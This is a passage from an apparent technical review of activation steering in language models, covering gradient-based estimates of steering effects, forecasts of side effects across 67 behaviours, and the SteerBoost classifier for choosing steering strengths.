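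Constant steering can also make the model repeat itself. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Since Since Since", and proposes a steering strength that decays as the text goes on. Language models tend to repeat words already in the context, so once the model has written a word that steering promotes, that word probably becomes even more likely. In one test in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), full steering raised the perplexity of the text from 23.0 to 48.6 and its repetition score from 0.01 to 0.12.

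### What would a first-order estimate for whole texts require?

Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the sampling of words, but a method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE avoids the problem. Let $R(y)$ be the score of a finished text $y$, and $\pi_\alpha(y)$ the probability that the steered model writes it. The expected score is the sum of $\pi_\alpha(y)R(y)$ over all texts. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the slope of the expected score is

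$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[R(y)\sum_t \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log \pi_\alpha(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The score itself doesn't need a derivative, so it can come from a second language model or a human reader.

To estimate the slope at zero strength, a researcher samples $N$ unsteered texts and scores them. A backward run through each text gives $G(y_i)$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the activation, summed over the steered positions. The estimated slope for any direction $v$ is then

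$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - \bar{R}_i)\; G(y_i)\cdot v$$

where $\bar{R}_i$ is the average score of the other texts. Subtracting it reduces the noise without biasing the estimate. As with the next-token gradient, the candidates enter only through a dot product, so the same texts serve all of them.

The estimate is noisy. Suppose each sampled token's log-probability has a slope along $v$ with a standard deviation of 0.5. These slopes average zero given the preceding text, so their variances add, and the sum over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of about 11. If the score is yes or no with even odds, each text's contribution to the estimated slope of the average score has a standard deviation of about 5.6. Getting the standard error of that estimate down to 0.1 takes roughly 3,100 texts for a single prompt.

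Steering directly with one vector at strength 1 takes only 50 steered and 50 unsteered texts to reach the same standard error. The gradient starts to need fewer texts than direct steering at around 60 candidate vectors, and for 16,384 candidates it needs about 260 times fewer. Predicting the effect at strength 4 means multiplying the slope and its error by 4, so the gradient needs 16 times as many texts to match the precision of direct measurement. For 16,384 candidates, that is still about 16 times fewer texts than direct steering. Even with a standard error of 0.1, the highest estimated slope among 16,384 directions with no real effect would be about 0.4 by chance.

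In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this gradient to build steering vectors rather than to rank existing ones. They add a separate vector at each position, just before the output matrix, so they don't need to backpropagate through the layers. The search samples 256 or 1,024 answers per prompt, each up to 512 tokens long. The best answers from the search had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, though in one of the six they tied with sampling the same number of unsteered answers.

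Their analysis also shows when next-token side effects add up to the side effect on a whole text. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered distributions over whole texts, and $u_t$ the push at position $t$. The gradient splits exactly into two parts:

$$\nabla_{u_t} D = \mathbb{E}\big[F_t u_t\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{u_t}\log \pi_u(y_t \mid y_{<t})\;\ell_{>t}\big]$$

$F_t$ measures how sensitive the probabilities at position $t$ are to the push, and $\ell_{>t}$ is the logarithm of the factor by which steering multiplies the probability of the rest of the text. The term with $F_t$ is the direct effect on the current token, and the other term is the effect through later tokens. The later-token term shrinks with the square of the pushes, so for tiny pushes the direct effects are enough. For an expected score $R$, however, the text the model writes next matters even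 to first order.

The result gives no guarantee for large pushes. Entesari and colleagues also measured divergence only on text from the unsteered model, so they did not measure how steering changes the context.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, average the same kind of gradient into one fixed vector. Their simplest test shows how this vector can succeed where a mean difference fails. An agent in a grid can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. At the square where the routes split, the activation is the same whichever route the agent then takes, so the mean difference there is zero, but the gradients of the two choices differ. The agent took the upper route 43% of the time without steering, 41% with the mean difference and 82% with the gradient vector. Poupart et al. also tested the method on chess and simulated football, but not on language models.

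### Which next-token results carry over to written text?

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares multiple-choice results for mean-difference steering with judged answers to open questions. The table gives the average score for each behaviour on the open questions.

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
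| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steerability on multiple-choice questions carried over cleanly to written answers for sycophancy, but for refusal it did so only when steering against the behaviour. Steering in either direction raised hallucination by about the same amount, which no first-order estimate can predict. In 12 of 288 matched sets, at least one written answer still hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that multiple-choice questions can't show. The researchers removed these sets before judging.

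Part of the difference may come from the vectors. In a multiple-choice test, the answer letter is a natural place to record activations, but free text has no such token. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers three alternatives: the last position before the answer, the last token of the answer, and an average over the whole answer.

Earlier examples give mixed evidence on whether next-token effects predict the generated text. Power Steering's Jacobian directions nearly matched MELBO on the first token but did worse when the generated text was judged. Removing the sharpest directions from a steering vector barely changed next-token scores but clearly changed the generated text. By contrast, most of the accuracy gain from Sinii and colleagues' vector came from the first token of the answer.

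Steering can also succeed on its target while changing the rest of the text. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered verb tense and aspect, then compared steered with unsteered outputs using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Among outputs with the intended grammar, similarity averaged 0.77 when the model was translating and 0.56 when it wrote a sentence of its own choosing. In the second task the topic sometimes changed completely, which a gradient for verb endings can't predict.

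### Forecasting side effects across 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tests whether measurements of the unsteered model can predict changes like these. The researchers listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, refusal and giving minimal answers, and computed a mean-difference vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for.

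They steered with each of these vectors on 96 prompts at five strengths, sampling four answers each time. They used only strengths that raised perplexity by at most 20% and didn't make the text degenerate. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a line to the scores against strength. They put the average slopes in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each matrix required about 128,000 answers. At these moderate strengths, the scores changed almost linearly.

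Between a third and a half of the tested pairs had a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't correctly predict the signs of both effects in such a pair.

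The researchers' own forecast for the effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j \cdot W v_i$$

where $r_j$ is a linear probe for the behaviour, and $W$ is a linear map that predicts the activation four to five layers above the push. They fitted both on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. The formula has the form of a gradient estimate, with $W^\top r_j$ in place of the gradient. But $W$ comes from correlations in ordinary text, and the study didn't test the actual Jacobian. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects of a new steering vector, for behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

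| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe with the measured shift in activation | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Side effects of the most similar vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

The methods in the last two rows need steered runs. The method in the third row needs some too, because the researchers tuned the map's regularisation strength on the measured side effects of other vectors. When they fixed this strength in advance, the correlations on the two Gemma models fell to 0.269 and 0.326, slightly below those of the probe without the map.

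The forecast got the sign right for 68%, 78% and 71% of the tenth of side effects it ranked largest on the three models, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The paper describes this as far better than simple baselines, but its appendix reports 66%, 75% and 67% for the plain cosine, and the difference isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. A low cosine similarity to the refusal direction also doesn't show that a vector will leave refusal unchanged, because vectors more similar to that direction didn't increase refusal more.

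Without steered data, the forecast was worse at predicting which behaviours would change most than a ranking by their average response to other steering vectors. Of the top five behaviours in that ranking, 42–54% were among the largest side effects, compared with 25–34% for the forecast. Copying the side effects of the most similar vector gave 49–52%. Unsteered data was more useful for comparing whole vectors. The length of $Wv$ correlated with a vector's total side effects at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65, or 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56 after adjusting for the different strengths used.

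Replacing the predicted activation shift with the measured one barely improved the forecast, so the linear map wasn't the main source of error. Refitting the probes to steered data raised the correlations for new vectors to 0.65–0.70. The shift therefore contains much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

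A short steered run shows more directly what will happen. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built ASTEER, a dataset of 1.42 million steered answers. It covers 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 45 steering strengths for mean differences and 18 for probe weights. A language model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer is incoherent). Only 11–23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. Formatting concepts such as using emojis succeeded less often than tones or personas.

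The SteerBoost classifier runs the unsteered model over the first six tokens of the steered answer and compares its activations with the steered model's at several layers. Because the tokens are identical, any difference comes from steering, not from different text. A set of decision trees then predicts the label from these differences, the steering strength and the vector's length.

Fan and colleagues measured accuracy by macro-F1. For each of the three labels, F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases the classifier finds, and macro-F1 is the average across labels. For mean differences, it was about 0.80 on concepts from the training data and 0.69–0.72 on new ones. A classifier given only strength and vector length scored 0.68–0.78 on familiar concepts but 0.52–0.64 on new ones, so the activations matter most when the concept is new. SteerBoost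 found 87–93% of oversteered answers. It did worst on successful answers, mistaking 20–37% of them for understeered.

For mean-difference vectors, the first two tokens accounted for over three-quarters of the classifier's feature importance. One of the most useful features was how closely the shift in later activations stayed aligned with the steering vector. To first order, that shift is $\alpha Jv$, which a forward-mode pass could compute without steering, but Fan and colleagues didn't test the feature computed this way.

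SteerBoost chose a steering strength for each prompt and concept. It ranked all the strengths using short runs, then generated full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. It found a working strength about 98% as often as generating full answers at every strength did, using about 11% as many tokens. Raising the strength until steering worked took about two and a half times as many tokens as SteerBoost.

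SteerBoost takes less compute than generating full answers, but it needs a steered run for every vector, strength and prompt, so it isn't a local estimate. Screening 16,384 features at 6 strengths on 50 prompts would take 4.9 million short runs. It is better suited to choosing strengths for features already shortlisted using gradients.
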